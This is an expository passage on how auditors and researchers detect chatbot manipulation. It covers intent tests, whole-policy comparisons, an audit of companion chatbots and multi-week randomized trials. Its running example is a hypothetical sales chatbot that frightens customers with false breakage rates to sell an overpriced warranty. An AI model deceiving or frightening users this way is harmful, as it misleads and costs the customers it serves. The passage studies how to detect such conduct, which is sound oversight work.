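The test is more useful for the beliefs that lead to a sale. Suppose the frightening chatbot leaves customers thinking that half of all laptops break. The auditor has a customer say at the outset that she already believes this. If the chatbot then skips the frightening part and goes straight to the offer, it intended to create the false belief. An honest adviser can also skip the explanation if a customer already knows the 5% and the 300 euros, so in that case the test shows an intention to inform. The auditor distinguishes the two by checking the beliefs against the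 facts, without having to decide what either should have said.

This test would identify deliberate deception fairly well, but it would miss manipulation by habit. A chatbot that frightens everyone would do the same to customers who already believe the worst or have already paid, so the test would find no intention, just as it found none in the agent that ran past the coin. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent can accept this result, but anyone mainly concerned with protecting customers needs another way to detect habitual manipulation, because it frightens customers just as much.

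### Comparing whole policies

A chatbot's policy determines how likely each possible conversation is. Instead of ruling on any one utterance, an auditor can let different groups of people use different policies and compare what happens to them. If *Y* is an outcome such as buying the warranty, the effect of a policy π relative to a reference policy π₀ is

E[*Y* | π] − E[*Y* | π₀]

Comparing policies avoids several of the difficulties with single utterances. Near-duplicate wordings no longer distort the average, and random variation between runs is part of what the auditor measures. The total also includes influence that builds up over many messages. Akbulut and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they measured people's beliefs, since each set of instructions to Gemini amounts to a policy.

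It still needs a reference policy, and the choice of reference can hide the effect of frightening customers. The chatbot that frightens 60% of customers sells the warranty to 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15% = 36% of them. Without any advice, 35% would have bought it. The policy looks harmless compared with having no chatbot, because it raises sales by only one percentage point. The sales it loses by informing some customers honestly nearly offset the sales it gains by frightening others. It raises sales by 21 points compared with a chatbot that always states the plain facts.

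An auditor can reduce this cancelling out by looking at each group of customers separately. If the chatbot mainly frightens anxious people, for instance, the effect on them will be much larger than one point. But this only works if the auditor thinks of the right groups.

### An audit of companion chatbots

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated policies from about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1 and two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. They wanted to know how each system responds when users are distressed, ask for help with personal troubles or express strong beliefs. They argue that nobody can assess a system's safety from individual replies alone, because harm may come from a pattern that develops over weeks.

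They first had to group the replies by meaning. They used seven categories for the chatbot and five for the user. The chatbot's categories included practical support, follow-up questions, agreement with a belief, and pushback or referral to outside help. A language model labelled every turn, and they used the labels to estimate the probability of each kind of response to each kind of message.

When users expressed distress that came from within, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer practical support, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 also asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions, a trend that can't be seen in any single reply.

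The labelling model found only about a third of the replies that human annotators marked as pushing back, setting a boundary or referring the user elsewhere, so the true rates of these replies are probably higher than the audit reports. The systems also had different users. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study with 110 participants, while users of the other two apps donated theirs. Chu and colleagues therefore describe the gaps between systems as differences between datasets and settings, not as properties of the platforms alone.

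The study compared GPT-4.1 with the other platforms and with its own earlier weeks. These comparisons can show that a policy differs or has changed, but whether fewer questions are bad for a distressed user depends on what a good listener would do in the fourth week. This is the same problem as the honest adviser's, over a longer period.

### Trials that run for weeks

Researchers can also randomly assign people to policies and follow them over time. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The reference is life without the chatbot, with word games filling the time. This comparison suits studying whether companion chatbots help or harm people's social lives. It could not show whether any harm came from manipulation, because the two groups differ in everything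 a chatbot does.

A trial can isolate one feature by varying its strength. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and assigned participants to different strengths.

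This design partly avoids the need for a neutral policy. If an outcome worsens steadily as the strength increases, the researchers can report the change per step without deciding which strength is neutral. They would need to choose a neutral strength only to say where acceptable warmth ends and manipulation begins.

Long trials also lose participants. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared an empathetic physical activity coaching chatbot with a non-empathetic one. The average weekly change in people's confidence in their own abilities was about the same with both, but 18 participants did not complete all six weeks. If a chatbot's manner affects who stays, the remaining groups may not be comparable, and a manipulative chatbot could look good because the people it upset had left.

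Even a perfect trial comparing two policies would not show which message was at fault. Suppose a chatbot first frightens the customer and later asks whether to add the warranty. If it sends both messages, 50% of customers buy the warranty; if it sends only one or neither, 35% do. Removing either message would therefore lower the purchase rate by 15 percentage points. Attributing 15 points to each message would give a total of 30, twice the effect of the whole policy.

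A regulator may not need to determine which replies were to blame. If a shop's sales instruction raises purchases of an overpriced warranty from 25.5% to 36%, the regulator can order the shop to remove the instruction. But a customer who wants her 90 euros back has to show how the chatbot's messages affected her, and an average over thousands of other conversations cannot establish that.
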